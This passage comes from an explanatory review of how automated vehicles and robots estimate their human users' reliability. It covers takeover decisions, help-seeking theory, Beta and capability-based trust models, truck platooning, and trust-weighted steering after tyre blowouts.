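If the car will probably leave its domain within the horizon, the controller issues a warning. If that probability passes a second, higher threshold, the controller chooses between a takeover request and an emergency stop by comparing the expected utility of manual and automated driving, including safety, comfort and travel time. If the person takes over but drives much worse than forecast, the car makes an emergency stop. Prototypes from the European MEDIATOR project also compare the driver's fitness with the automation's.

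This rule doesn't include the expected utility of stopping. In the four-option example, handing over is better than driving on when r is above about 0.63, but better than stopping only when r is above 0.83. If r is 0.7, a car following the rule would request a takeover with an expected loss of 1.64, even though the loss from stopping is 1. Separate alarms for a sleepy or distracted driver reduce this risk, but comparing all the options directly would be better.

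The record of past takeovers counts how often the driver fell short of the controller's forecast, so it partly measures how good the forecasts were. On a scale from 0 to 1, a driver who scores 0.45 after a forecast of 0.40 improves their record, while one who scores 0.85 after a forecast of 0.90 worsens theirs, despite driving far better.

### Planning around the human's trust

Two experiments with real people have tested planning with a hidden human state. In both, the hidden state was the person's trust in a robot (natural trust), whereas a car needs to estimate how far it can trust its user. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), participants supervised a simulated robot arm on wheels as it collected objects from grocery shelves.

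In each trial, the robot either tried to collect an object itself or asked the person to steer its arm with a joystick. The person could interrupt an attempt. The team scored 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, 1 if it asked for help, 0 if the person interrupted and −4 if it failed. On its own, the robot succeeded in 97% of easy trials and 75% of hard ones, where an obstacle was in the way.

The researchers first had the robot ask at random, and used data from 33 participants to fit a model in which trust was either high or low. In hard trials, people with high trust let the robot proceed 94% of the time, and those with low trust 43%. Under the resulting policy, the robot never asks in easy trials, and asks in hard ones when the probability of high trust is below about 0.73.

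Simple arithmetic gives the same threshold. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Interruptions reduce this to about 1.18 points if trust is high and 0.54 if it is low. Asking is worth 1 point, so the two options break even when the probability of high trust is about 0.73.

The researchers then tested this policy with 18 new participants and compared it with a policy that ignored trust and never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the other. The choice of baseline is debatable because, leaving trust aside, the researchers estimated that trying a hard object was worth 1.02 points and asking was worth 1. A robot that asked in every hard trial would have been a useful further comparison. Mangalindan and colleagues also suggest that asking for help in hard trials can repair low trust, but they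 estimate the probability of this at 0.13 with an uncertainty of 0.17, so the effect could be zero.

Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, also had the supervisor keep a cursor inside a moving ball. They fitted a model to data from 11 participants and tested the resulting policy on five others. Under this policy, the robot asks for help in hard trials if the person's trust is low or if they seem to be neglecting the ball to watch the robot. The median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked, and interruptions fell from 23 to 16. With only five people tested, this is weak evidence of the size of the benefit.

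The rate at which people interrupted the robot matters more for cars. It was 0.095 while they had the ball to follow, compared with 0.173 in earlier work without a second task. Mangalindan and Srivastava suggest divided attention as the reason. Likewise, a driver may never intervene because she is satisfied with the car's driving or because she is reading.

A vehicle that estimates how far to trust its user would need a different model.

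| Part of the model | Human's trust in the robot | Vehicle's trust in its user |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | High or low trust | Readiness and reliability in this situation |
| Evidence | Whether the person interrupts | Answers, handover responses and the car's stability afterwards |
| What changes the state | The robot's successes, failures and requests | Fatigue, attention, practice and the request itself |
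| Value of asking | Always 1 point | Depends on whether the person gets it right |

The last row matters most. In both experiments, a request earned 1 point however well the person handled the joystick. Suppose a failure by the person had instead lost 4 points, as a failure by the robot did. Asking would then beat trying at low trust only if the person succeeded more than about 91% of the time, and it would never be worthwhile at high trust.

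Interruptions would also be harder to interpret. In the experiments, an interruption is evidence of low trust. It could be evidence for or against the person's reliability, because the person may have prevented a failure or stopped an attempt that would have succeeded, and the robot never observes which.

*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what a car needs. Its learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, and at each step it can learn either from its own result or from an expert's. The paper proposes ways for the learner to infer when to trust the expert, and to protect itself if the expert is ineffective or compromised. But the expert's results only give the learner information, whereas the person's driving also affects what happens to a car that hands over control.

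### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Everything so far assumes that the car can at least roughly recognise its situation. When conditions are unknown, it first has to detect this. One method is to describe each situation with a list of numbers, such as lane width, light level and traffic density, and measure the distance to the most similar situation on record. If the distance is above a threshold, the situation counts as unfamiliar. How well this works depends on which numbers are chosen. If the list leaves out the colour of the lane markings, the car may treat temporary yellow lines painted over white ones as familiar.

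Another method has the machine ask an expert for help when its own uncertainty is too high. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this to robots whose neural networks turn camera images and instructions into movements. A separately trained predictor estimates the robot's uncertainty. Asking for help based on this estimate gave a success rate 6.5 percentage points higher than asking equally often at random moments. The predictor also worked better than a direct measure of the robot's uncertainty between possible movements.

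A new car must usually also decide when to ask before it has had much experience with its user. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a set of test environments for this problem. The agent trains without interacting with the expert, then has to decide when to act alone and when to give up control in surroundings that have changed since training.

### Why the estimate of the user may not carry over

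A car that detects unfamiliar conditions may respond by relying on its user, but its estimate of her ability comes from familiar conditions. *When Context Dominates* (2026) draws on theories in which takeover performance depends on how the demands of the task interact with the driver's attention and situational awareness. Forty smooth takeovers on a dry motorway are therefore weak evidence about a takeover on ice. A record made up mostly of easy takeovers also tends to overstate how well the user will handle hard ones, which are where the car needs her most.

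Conditions that are new to the car may be familiar to the user, who may have driven through the same roadworks every morning this week in another car. The vehicle therefore needs to compare the current situation both with situations its automation has handled and with situations in which it has observed the user.

One cautious approach is to give her record less weight when the current situation is less like the ones it covers. In another invented example, the readiness estimate from her record is 0.95, and the car assumes 0.60 for an unknown driver. If the similarity justifies a weight of only 0.3 on her record, the combined estimate is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60, or about 0.71. This is below the 0.83 needed for a handover in the four-option example, which would require a weight of at least two-thirds on her record.

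Taking over a task partway through is also a different skill from doing it from the start. In *EqC* (2026), an alarm signals when a clothes-folding robot needs help, and an AI agent powered by GPT-6 Astra takes over. The agent first practised the whole task on the real robot, then practised separately from half-folded states like those that trigger the alarm. Most drivers have never practised taking the wheel in the middle of a manoeuvre that a car began.

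### What theory guarantees for agents that ask

A car crash can't be undone, but most theories of machine learning assume that a learner can recover from any mistake. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that cannot recover but can ask a mentor. At each step it either acts on its own or asks and does what the mentor would do. The aim is to maximise the probability of avoiding catastrophe at every step. This is the product of the probabilities for the individual steps, so even an agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

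Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most regions, and the small risks from its wrong guesses accumulate.

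They then add two assumptions. The mentor's behaviour has to follow a pattern simple enough to learn, and lessons have to carry over between similar situations. Formally, if μ(s, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation s, and π(s) is the mentor's choice there, then for any two situations s and s′

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Using the mentor's choice from another situation therefore changes the risk by at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two.

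Under these assumptions, an agent can ask less and less often and still end up nearly as safe as the mentor. The algorithm gives weights to many candidate policies and usually follows one of them. It asks at random now and then to update the weights. It also asks whenever it has no record of the mentor, in a similar situation, choosing the action it is about to take. For example, a car about to drive through a gap would need a record of the mentor driving through a similar gap, and records of the mentor stopping at similar gaps would not count.

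Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to Markov decision processes, where the agent also has to perform its task well. They prove that an agent can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent and the agent is never reset.

The rate of asking may fall very slowly, however. Plaut and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of requests over T decisions, which grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions in the description of a situation. With all constant factors set to 1 for illustration, the limit for a million decisions would be about 100,000 requests if n is 2, and about 530,000 if n is 10. A realistic description of traffic has far more than ten dimensions. The researchers say that the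 algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of requests.

The proof also assumes that the agent can measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions, and nobody has one. It further assumes that the agent can observe the whole state, which is false for any car that has to estimate whether its driver is alert.

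For artificial trust, the greatest limit of these models is their assumption that the mentor, though not necessarily perfect, always answers in time and follows a fixed policy. A driver who grows tired does not follow a fixed policy. The models also guarantee only that the agent will do almost as well as the mentor. The 2024 paper argues that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such person exists. A car that asks whenever conditions are unfamiliar is therefore only as safe as the person it asks, so it still needs its own estimate of how far to trust that person.

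### The cost of asking too often

The penalties for asking whenever in doubt soon add up, even though asking can seem cautious. In the four-option example, each request carries a penalty of 0.4, while driving on carries only 0.1 if the road is clear. Each needless question therefore adds at least 0.3, and twenty of them add as much as one wrong answer.

Frequent questions may also make the user's answers less accurate. Suppose she starts with an error rate of 0.05, and each needless question raises it by 0.01 because she stops paying attention to them. After six needless questions her error rate is 0.11, and the car can no longer justify asking her at the roadworks. A planner that considers one request at a time cannot anticipate this. It would have to include her patience in the hidden state and save its questions for when the answers matter.

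A question disturbs people less if the machine can wait for an answer. In the experiment with the moving ball, people generally followed it slightly better when the robot asked for help than when it worked alone. The robot stood still until they were ready, so they could finish with the ball first. A car at motorway speed cannot wait like this, though a driverless car that has stopped safely can. Remote staff have a different problem, because many vehicles may need their help at once, as happened during a power failure in San Francisco.

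The number of requests should not fall to zero either. The algorithm from 2024 asks some of its questions at random because it would otherwise stop learning. A car has a similar reason to occasionally ask its user a question to which it already has the answer. The question carries a penalty of 0.4, but it helps the car estimate her error rate, and a wrong answer can do no harm because the route does not depend on it.

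## Statistical models of a user's reliability

In most of the planning examples so far, the user's readiness and error rate were known. A car has to estimate them from the times it has relied on her, which may be few.

### Counting good and bad outcomes

The simplest method is to count. The car labels each occasion as good or bad, using evidence such as how quickly the user took over and how steadily the car drove afterwards. Let p be the unknown probability of a good outcome. The car represents its belief about p with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. These act like outcomes already on record, a of them good and b of them bad. After s good outcomes and f bad ones, the car's estimate of p is

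estimate = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

If a and b are both 1, the car starts by treating every value of p as equally likely (a uniform prior). Nine good outcomes in ten then give an estimate of 10/12, or 0.83. This is below the raw success rate of 0.9 because the starting values pull the estimate towards one half, and ten outcomes are too few to outweigh them. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% probability that p lies between 0.59 and 0.98.

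In the four-option example, handing over was better than stopping only if the probability that the user was ready was above about 0.83, so a driver with this record is right at the break-even point. Another good outcome would raise the estimate for her to 0.85, and a bad one would lower it to 0.77. Uncertainty about p doesn't affect the immediate decision, because the expected loss depends only on the estimate. It does affect whether the car should gather more evidence, since the next outcome could change the decision.

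With so little data, the starting values strongly affect the estimate. Suppose a manufacturer knows that 90% of its customers' takeovers go well, and weights this knowledge as 20 outcomes (a = 18, b = 2). If a new user's first takeover goes badly, her estimated reliability is then 0.86. With a uniform prior, it would be 0.33.

The method needs little memory, since the car stores only two numbers. Several of the models that Vinanzi and colleagues reviewed use Beta distributions, mostly to predict people's trust in robots. But a plain count doesn't account for how hard each task was. For example, a driver might have made 40 takeovers on dry roads, all good, and two in heavy rain, one good and one bad. The count puts her reliability at 42/44, or 0.95, which is too optimistic for her next takeover in the rain. A separate count for rain gives 0.5, but it is based on only two outcomes. If the car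 distinguished four kinds of weather, three kinds of road, three levels of traffic, and day from night, it would need 72 separate counts, and most of them would stay empty for years.

A plain count also ignores the order of events. If a driver with 950 good outcomes in 1,000 starts taking a medicine that makes her drowsy, it would take 55 bad outcomes in a row to bring the estimate of her reliability below 0.90.

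Wrong labels bias the estimate of a user's reliability. If the car mislabels one outcome in ten at random, a user who is right 95% of the time will appear to be right 86% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time will appear to be right 58% of the time. Collecting more outcomes doesn't remove this bias and only makes the car more confident in the wrong figure. If the car never relied on the user in some situation, it has no outcome to label.

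### Tasks and capabilities

A car could combine evidence from easy and hard conditions if it knew how demanding each one was. *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents a model based on this idea. The model is bi-directional because it can represent either a person's trust in a robot or a robot's trust in a person.

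The model describes each task by the level of each capability it requires, on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking over at the roadworks might require 0.8 for attention and 0.6 for vehicle handling. The person also has a level of each capability, but the robot has only a belief about it. Trust is the probability that the person succeeds at the task, given that belief.

When the robot is the one doing the trusting, its belief about each capability is a range between a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u, with every value in between equally likely. If the task requires a level c between the two bounds, then

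trust = (u − c) / (u − ℓ)

Trust is 1 if c is at or below the lower bound and 0 if it is at or above the upper bound. For a task that requires several capabilities, the robot multiplies the trust values for each capability. When a person is doing the trusting, the model replaces the sharp cut-off between success and failure with a gradual curve.

The range starts at 0 to 1. When the person succeeds at a task inside the range, the lower bound rises to that task's requirement, and when they fail at one, the upper bound falls to it. A success above the upper bound raises that bound and a failure below the lower bound lowers that bound, so surprising results widen the range. This invented example tracks the belief about one driver's vehicle handling, for roadworks that require 0.6.

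| What the car observes | Lower bound | Upper bound | Trust at the roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Success at a task requiring 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Failure at a task requiring 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Failure at a task requiring 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| Five successes at tasks requiring 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.43 |

The failure at difficulty 0.9 barely lowers the car's trust in the user, because many good drivers would fail there too. The failure at 0.2 lowers trust a lot, and no number of successes at equally easy tasks will restore it. A single success at 0.5 would bring trust back to 0.75, but the car has to let her try something that hard.

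The same rule makes the model sensitive to mistakes about task difficulty. If a road has a patch of ice that the car's sensors miss, the car may record a takeover there as a failure at an easy task. *Using Trust for Heterogeneous Human-Robot Team Task Allocation* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each task's requirements are given in advance. A car would have to estimate the requirements of a stretch of road, and its estimates would be worst in unknown conditions.

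A failure can also count against the wrong capability. The step-by-step rule updates every capability after each task, so if a driver misses a takeover request because she is reading, the vehicle also lowers its trust in her handling. Multiplying the results for each capability also assumes that capabilities vary independently, but drowsiness impairs attention and handling together. For example, a driver might be drowsy 30% of the time, when she can neither pay attention nor handle the vehicle, and always able to do both otherwise. She would succeed 70% of the time at tasks that need both, but multiplying 0.7 by 0.7 gives an estimate of 49%.

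Azevedo-Sa and colleagues also offer a slower method that is less sensitive to a single odd result. The robot keeps the whole history, works out the success rate for tasks of each difficulty, and picks the bounds that fit these rates best.

The model was tested on people in only one direction, the human's trust in the machine. In an online experiment, 284 participants rated how much sensing and processing ability an automated vehicle would need for each of four driving tasks. They then watched short videos of a simulated vehicle succeeding or failing at three of the tasks. After each video, they rated their trust in the vehicle to carry out the fourth.

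The model's predictions of trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, were off by 0.196 on average. The average error was 0.220 for a model that compared the wording of the task descriptions and 0.280 for one that didn't distinguish between tasks. This is good evidence that people take difficulty into account when they extend their trust from one driving task to another, but not that a car can measure a driver's capabilities in the same way.

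The researchers tested the machine's trust in a person only in simulation. They gave random tasks to a simulated agent with two fixed, unspecified capabilities. The agent usually succeeded if both capabilities met a task's requirements and usually failed otherwise. The robot's belief about these capabilities moved closer to the true values as it observed more tasks, but the agent behaved exactly as the model assumes and never got tired or improved. In a similar example by Ali and colleagues, the robot fitted its belief to 800 observed tasks, which a driver who took over twice a day would need more than a year to produce. Ali and colleagues left the question of how much data the method needs to future work.

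### Inferring hidden qualities from visible cues

A car with a new user has no past outcomes to count, but it can look for visible cues to the user's competence and willingness. In *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork* (2024), Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues at Delft University of Technology consider which hidden qualities a machine should try to infer from such cues.

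The candidate qualities come from a theory of trust between people, which lists ability, benevolence (wanting what is good for the other party) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). Which of these matters depends on the task. Integrity is important in rescue work, where a worker may have to make moral decisions, while ability may be enough on an assembly line.

For short or urgent encounters, Centeio Jorge and colleagues point to swift trust, which people form from first impressions and outside information and then adjust as they go. Similarly, a rental car can start with a Beta prior based on other drivers and update it as it observes the new one. But surface cues can mislead, and a car that gave older drivers a low starting estimate would treat the careful ones unfairly.

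Willingness can also vary from task to task. *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) points out that people may choose a task because they prefer it, because it is nearby or because it takes less effort. The paper proposes an experiment in which a machine infers these preferences and takes on the tasks its human partner likes least.

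A single count doesn't separate unwillingness to answer from inability to answer correctly. Suppose a user ignores four help requests out of ten and answers the other six correctly. Counting silence as a bad outcome gives her a reliability of 7/12, or 0.58. Separate counts give an estimated probability of 0.58 that she answers and 7/8, or 0.88, that she is right when she does. If she doesn't answer, the car loses a few seconds but can still stop, whereas a wrong answer may send it into the work site. The car might therefore keep asking this user, but earlier, so that it has time to stop if she doesn't reply.

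The hard part is establishing which cues reveal which qualities. In their 2024 chapter with van Zoelen, Centeio Jorge and colleagues listed several techniques for computing hidden qualities from cues, including POMDPs and Bayesian networks. They concluded that nobody had yet successfully tested any of these techniques for estimating people's trustworthiness while interacting with them. Brain and heart recordings can provide objective data, but Centeio Jorge and colleagues considered them unrealistic in everyday teamwork.

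### A truck that scores the driver in front

Takeovers and help requests are rare, so a vehicle gets much more data about a person when it can observe them driving continuously, as in a truck platoon. *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (Li, Yu and Lu, 2026) considers a truck with a human driver followed by one or more automated trucks. Each automated truck has to decide how closely to drive behind the leader, and so how far to rely on the leader's driving.

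One proposal is for the follower to judge the leader on three qualities. Consistency means stable speed, smooth steering and predictable braking. Rule compliance includes signalling before a lane change and keeping to the speed limit. Context adaptability means adjusting to conditions, for instance by leaving a larger gap in the rain. This third criterion is meant to keep the follower from mistaking skilled adjustments for erratic driving.

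Context adaptability is the hardest of these to measure. If the leader brakes sharply for debris, the leader's truck may block the follower's view of it. The braking is correct but looks inconsistent, much like the sharp turn at the yellow lines. Li and colleagues suggest training software on data from expert drivers to distinguish correct reactions like these from inconsistent driving, but their simulation doesn't include this. The simulation combines all three qualities into one driving score between 0 and 1.

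The follower updates its trust by exponential smoothing, which mixes the old value with the latest score:

new trust = 0.8 × old trust + 0.2 × driving score

It then sets its following distance by the rule

gap = minimum gap × [1 + 0.5 × (1 − trust)]

The minimum gap is the distance the truck covers in one second, about 28 metres at 100 km/h. The gap would widen to 37.5 metres if trust fell to 0.3, and to about 42 metres if it fell to zero.

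The model also includes the leader's trust in the follower. The leader expects a gap of about 1.1 seconds and loses trust if the actual gap is much larger or smaller. The last part of the feedback loop is the assumption that the leader drives better the more they trust the follower. The leader's driving score rises linearly from 0.5 at no trust to 1 at full trust.

Li and colleagues have no data for this assumption, and they acknowledge that some drivers might get worse as they relax and pay less attention. The opposite assumption is at least as plausible for the user of a self-driving car, since the woman with the book reads because she trusts her car.

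They ran two simulations, each with the trucks travelling at about 100 km/h. In the positive one, both kinds of trust started at 0.8 and rose to nearly 1 within three seconds, while the gap settled at about 28 metres. In the negative one, both started at 0.6, and they forced the driving score down to 0.3 for half a second. The follower's trust fell to about 0.3, the gap widened to 37 or 38 metres, and the leader's trust fell moderately. Both kinds of trust and the gap returned to normal when the driving score did.

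Li and colleagues describe the negative case as a loop in which each side's distrust increases the other's, but this loop is weak with their settings. A leader who expects a gap of 1.1 seconds would rate a gap of 37.5 metres at about 0.90 out of 1. If the leader's trust settled at that level, the leader's driving score would fall only to about 0.95. The simulated trucks recover because the settings make lasting distrust nearly impossible, so their recovery is poor evidence that real platoons would recover. Li and colleagues list longer disturbances and lasting low trust among the cases that future models could examine.

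Linking the gap to trust is an older idea. In 2019 Garlichs and colleagues presented TriP, which detects misbehaving vehicles in a platoon. According to Li and colleagues, TriP gives the vehicle in front a trust score based on its consistency, and the follower adjusts its distance accordingly. They consider TriP a practical example of a machine evaluating human behaviour, but say it leaves out the expertise of professional drivers, which their own framework adds.

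### Forgetting and recovery

Exponential smoothing solves one problem with the plain count by gradually reducing the influence of old behaviour. With a weight of 0.8 on the past, an observation's influence halves after about three updates. How long this takes depends on how often the vehicle updates. In the negative simulation, trust fell almost to 0.3 in half a second, which takes at least 15 updates. At that rate, an observation's influence halves within about a tenth of a second, so the follower's trust is little more than a smoothed measure of the leader's current driving. If a car updated once per takeover, the same halving would take about three takeovers.

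Li and colleagues note that a longer memory smooths over brief errors but delays the response to lasting changes. The table shows this effect for a user whose estimate starts at 0.96, with a good outcome scored as 1 and a bad one as 0. The threshold of 0.90 is roughly where asking became better than stopping in the four-option example.

| Weight on the past | Estimate after one error | Good outcomes needed to get back above 0.90 | Errors in a row before it drops below 0.90 |
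|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | None | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | None | 7 |

A weight of 0.99 suits a skill that changes over months, but the estimate takes seven errors to fall below the threshold, which is far too many if the driver has fallen asleep. With a weight of 0.80, one error is enough, but this makes the estimate too sensitive to ordinary mistakes. For a steady user who errs once in 25 times, it would be below the threshold about 15% of the time.

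A car could keep an estimate of the driver's competence that changes slowly and an estimate of their readiness that changes quickly. After a bad takeover, it would lower the readiness estimate a lot and the competence estimate only slightly. It could also let the readiness estimate recover with time or new evidence, such as the driver's eyes returning to the road, because a tired driver becomes more reliable after a nap, even without a good takeover.

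Forgetting also limits how much a car can trust a user. Suppose the car starts with a uniform prior and multiplies its old counts by 0.8 before adding each new outcome. Nine good outcomes followed by a bad one then give an estimate of 0.69, while a bad one followed by nine good ones gives 0.82. The discounted counts never add up to more than five, so the estimate cannot rise above 6/7, or 0.86. A car that is 95% sure of its own plan should follow a user only if she errs less than 9.5% of the time. With this much forgetting, such a car would never follow anyone, because its estimate of a user's error rate would never fall below 14%.

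### Outcomes the car never observes

These recoveries all require the car to keep observing its user. If it stops asking her once its estimate of her reliability drops below 0.90, she cannot give the four correct answers that would bring the estimate back up.

In the task-allocation method by Ali and colleagues, the robot calculates the expected reward of giving each task to the human by multiplying its trust in the human by the reward for success, then subtracting the cost of using the human. It does the same calculation for itself and gives the task to whichever has the higher expected reward. It then updates its belief only about the one who did the task, so if the human never gets the task, the robot's belief about the human stays the same.

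The resulting errors are mostly underestimates of the user's reliability. Suppose a car starts every user with the manufacturer's prior of 18 good outcomes and 2 bad ones, and hands over only while its estimate is above 0.83. If it overestimates a user, it will keep relying on her, observe her mistakes and correct the estimate, but if the estimate falls too low, it will stop handing over and get no more evidence to correct it. Early bad luck will lead the car to permanently exclude about 3% of users who are reliable 95% of the time, and about 68% of those who are reliable 85% of the time, which is just good enough for a handover.

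Forgetting can partly fix this if old outcomes lose weight over time even when no new ones arrive, because the estimate then drifts back towards the prior. An excluded user eventually gets another chance under the manufacturer's prior of 0.90, but not under a uniform prior, where her estimate rises only to 0.5, which is still too low.

The car can also gather evidence about the user without relying on her. It can ask her questions whose answers it already knows, or observe her when she chooses to drive manually. It could also hand over control in easy conditions, but in the capability model, success at a task below the lower bound doesn't change the estimate of her capability. The informative tasks are those between the bounds, where the car doesn't know whether she will succeed, but trying them on a road puts people at risk.

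The user may also change in response to the car. The paper with de Visser describes a cycle in which the machine's decisions, and how it communicates them, affect the person's trust and behaviour, which then affect the machine's estimate. A driver whose car hardly ever asks her anything may reasonably conclude that it doesn't need her, and so pay less attention and get less practice. The car's low estimate of her reliability would then become accurate, and the car would have no way to detect that it had helped cause this.

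One remedy is to tell users how the vehicle has judged them. Li and colleagues suggest that a follower display a message when it widens the gap because of uncertain driving, so that the leader understands why. Vinanzi and colleagues go further and recommend that designers consider how people could contest a machine's assessment of them. A driver who knew that her car had rated her less reliable for swerving at roadworks could explain that she was following the yellow lines.

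### How researchers have tested such models

The review by Vinanzi and colleagues gives the broadest picture of this research. They found 1,916 papers published from 2013 to 2023 and kept the 101 that proposed a mathematical model of trust for a robot or software agent and tested it in an experiment. Fifty of these include artificial trust, and 40 of those 50 concern trust in humans. Ten of the 101 cover both directions of trust.

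The most common input is the person's performance at the task, which 17 of the 40 models use. Others use behavioural cues, the person's predictability or their expected capability. More than half of all 101 models are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same trust score. Most of these are weighted sums.

Two of the models address a decision similar to the car's choice of whose plan to follow. In Mahani and Wang's model, a human and a robot each plan a path, and the robot chooses between the paths based on its level of trust. In Dorbala and colleagues' model, a robot navigates an environment by accepting or rejecting a person's guidance. Mahani and Wang tested their model only in simulation, while Dorbala and colleagues also used a real robot.

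Researchers tested 55 of the 101 models only in simulation, 30 on physical machines, eight online and eight in a mixture of settings. These figures cover models of people's trust in machines as well as machines' trust in people, and Vinanzi and colleagues do not say how many of the second kind, the artificial-trust models, were tested with people. Even a test with people may not show whether a model's estimates are right, because in about a quarter of the papers the researchers judged the model by the trust score it produced. A robot can work beside a person and adjust its score after every task without anyone checking that score against the person's actual reliability. This may be why the Delft researchers wrote in 2024 that such methods still lacked a successful test.

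The review found no model in which an autonomous vehicle trusted a person. In all seven papers that used such a vehicle, the model estimated people's trust in it. The closest is a 2022 model by Khattar and Eskandarian, which the review classes under generic software agents. It infers a driver's state from recorded driving data and bases its trust on how accurate its predictions are.

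## Vehicle simulations that judge a driver by the car's stability

A car can use its motion sensors to measure how steadily it drives after following a person's steering or braking, and label the outcome as good or bad accordingly. Researchers have tried this mainly in simulation, usually with a mathematical model in place of a real driver.

### Five measures and a score

| Measure | Unit | What a high value can reveal | Harmless explanation |
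|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw rate: how fast the car turns about its vertical axis | Degrees per second | A swerve or the start of a spin | A bend in the road |
| Sideslip angle: the angle between where the car points and where it is going | Degrees | Tyres losing their grip | A patch of ice that nobody could have seen |
| Lateral acceleration: how hard the car accelerates sideways | Metres per second squared | Harsh cornering | A swerve around an obstacle |
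| Lane deviation: distance from the lane centre | Metres | Inattention or poor steering | Leaving room for a cyclist |
| Steering reversals: changes of steering direction above a set size, such as two degrees | Number per minute | Overcorrection | A gusty crosswind |

These values are of little use for judging a driver unless the road's curvature is also known. At 90 km/h on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a perfectly driven car has a yaw rate of 2.9 degrees per second and a lateral acceleration of 1.25 m/s². On a straight road, the same values would take the car over the lane markings in just over a second.

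To combine the measures, an engineer can divide each one by a limit, average the results and subtract the average from 1. Suppose the limits are 5 degrees per second for yaw rate (beyond what the road requires), 4 degrees for sideslip, 4 m/s² for lateral acceleration, 0.8 metres for lane deviation and 20 steering reversals a minute. A driver with values of 2, 1, 2, 0.4 and 10 scores 0.57. A second driver reaches the sideslip limit but stays at a tenth of every other limit, and she scores 0.72 even though her car is close to spinning. Subtracting the largest result from 1, instead of the average, corrects this by giving the first driver 0.50 and the second 0.

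A score like this can be an input to the smoothing update from the truck-platooning model, but it can also penalise good driving. In one example from Li and colleagues, a lead driver slows down to let another vehicle merge, which shows good judgement but would lower a score based on speed variability.

### The tyre-blowout controller

A burst tyre is a severe test for this approach, because it makes the car unstable whatever the driver does. The burst typically lasts about 0.1 seconds (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Development of A Novel Control-Oriented Vehicle Model for Tire Blowout*). It pushes the car sideways and twists it off course. A panicking driver may then steer too far or brake too hard, which can pull the tyre off its rim or roll the car over (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *A Novel IDS-based Control Design for Tire Blowout*).

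The same group built a controller that calculates how far to trust the driver after a tire blowout. In *A Novel Trust-Based Shared Steering Control for Automated Vehicles with Tire Blowout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) start with a Level 2 or Level 3 car whose normal steering controller may perform poorly in this emergency. The car therefore needs the driver's help, but the driver may make things worse.

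The controller has a module for "controller-to-human trust". It evaluates the driver's steering input and the resulting faults and performance, using factors specific to blowouts. From these it calculates a trust value, which it updates in real time. A second function converts this value into control authority, so the driver's share of the steering changes while the car is still recovering.

A common way to share steering is a weighted average. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *A Human-Oriented Cooperative Driving Approach*, write it as

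final steering angle = λ × automation's angle + (1 − λ) × driver's angle

where λ is the automation's control authority, between 0 and 1. In an invented example, a burst tyre pulls the car to the left. The automation turns the front wheels 2 degrees to the right, while the panicking driver turns them 8 degrees to the right. With equal authority, the wheels turn 5 degrees. If low trust in the driver raises λ to 0.9, they turn 2.6 degrees, and most of her overcorrection disappears.

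Li, Chen and colleagues tested their shared controller in simulation, using Simulink for the control software and CarSim for the vehicle's motion. The controller made the car more stable and safer after a blowout, even when a panicked driver steered wrongly and too much. This is evidence that a car can protect itself from a bad driver by trusting them less. A harder test would be a skilled driver who makes a large, fast correction that is right, since for the first fraction of a second it may look just like panic.

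The car could also act without the driver, as the group's 2021 controller does. It adds brief, strong turning corrections to its continuous ones, and it quickly straightened the car in simulation. *Emergency Motion Control of Autonomous Vehicles under Tire Blowout Conditions* (2025) presents another automatic controller, designed to keep lane deviation and heading error within preset limits. As such controllers improve, a driver must be more reliable for shared control to help.

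NSF, the US government's science funding agency, is supporting further work until June 2027 on shared control after blowouts. The plans include tests in a full-size vehicle.

### Mutual trust and uncertain drivers

The blowout controller accounts only for the car's trust in the driver. *Mutual trust based human-machine shared steering control of intelligent vehicles* (2025) argues that designers rarely consider the trust between driver and controller when they divide authority, and proposes steering control based on trust in both directions. Accounting for the driver's trust as well could help a car interpret her actions. If she pulls against the automation, she may be a poor driver or a good one who doesn't trust it. Lowering her authority makes sense in the first case but may deepen her distrust in the second. However, her trust is also hidden, so the car has to estimate it from much of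 the same steering behaviour.

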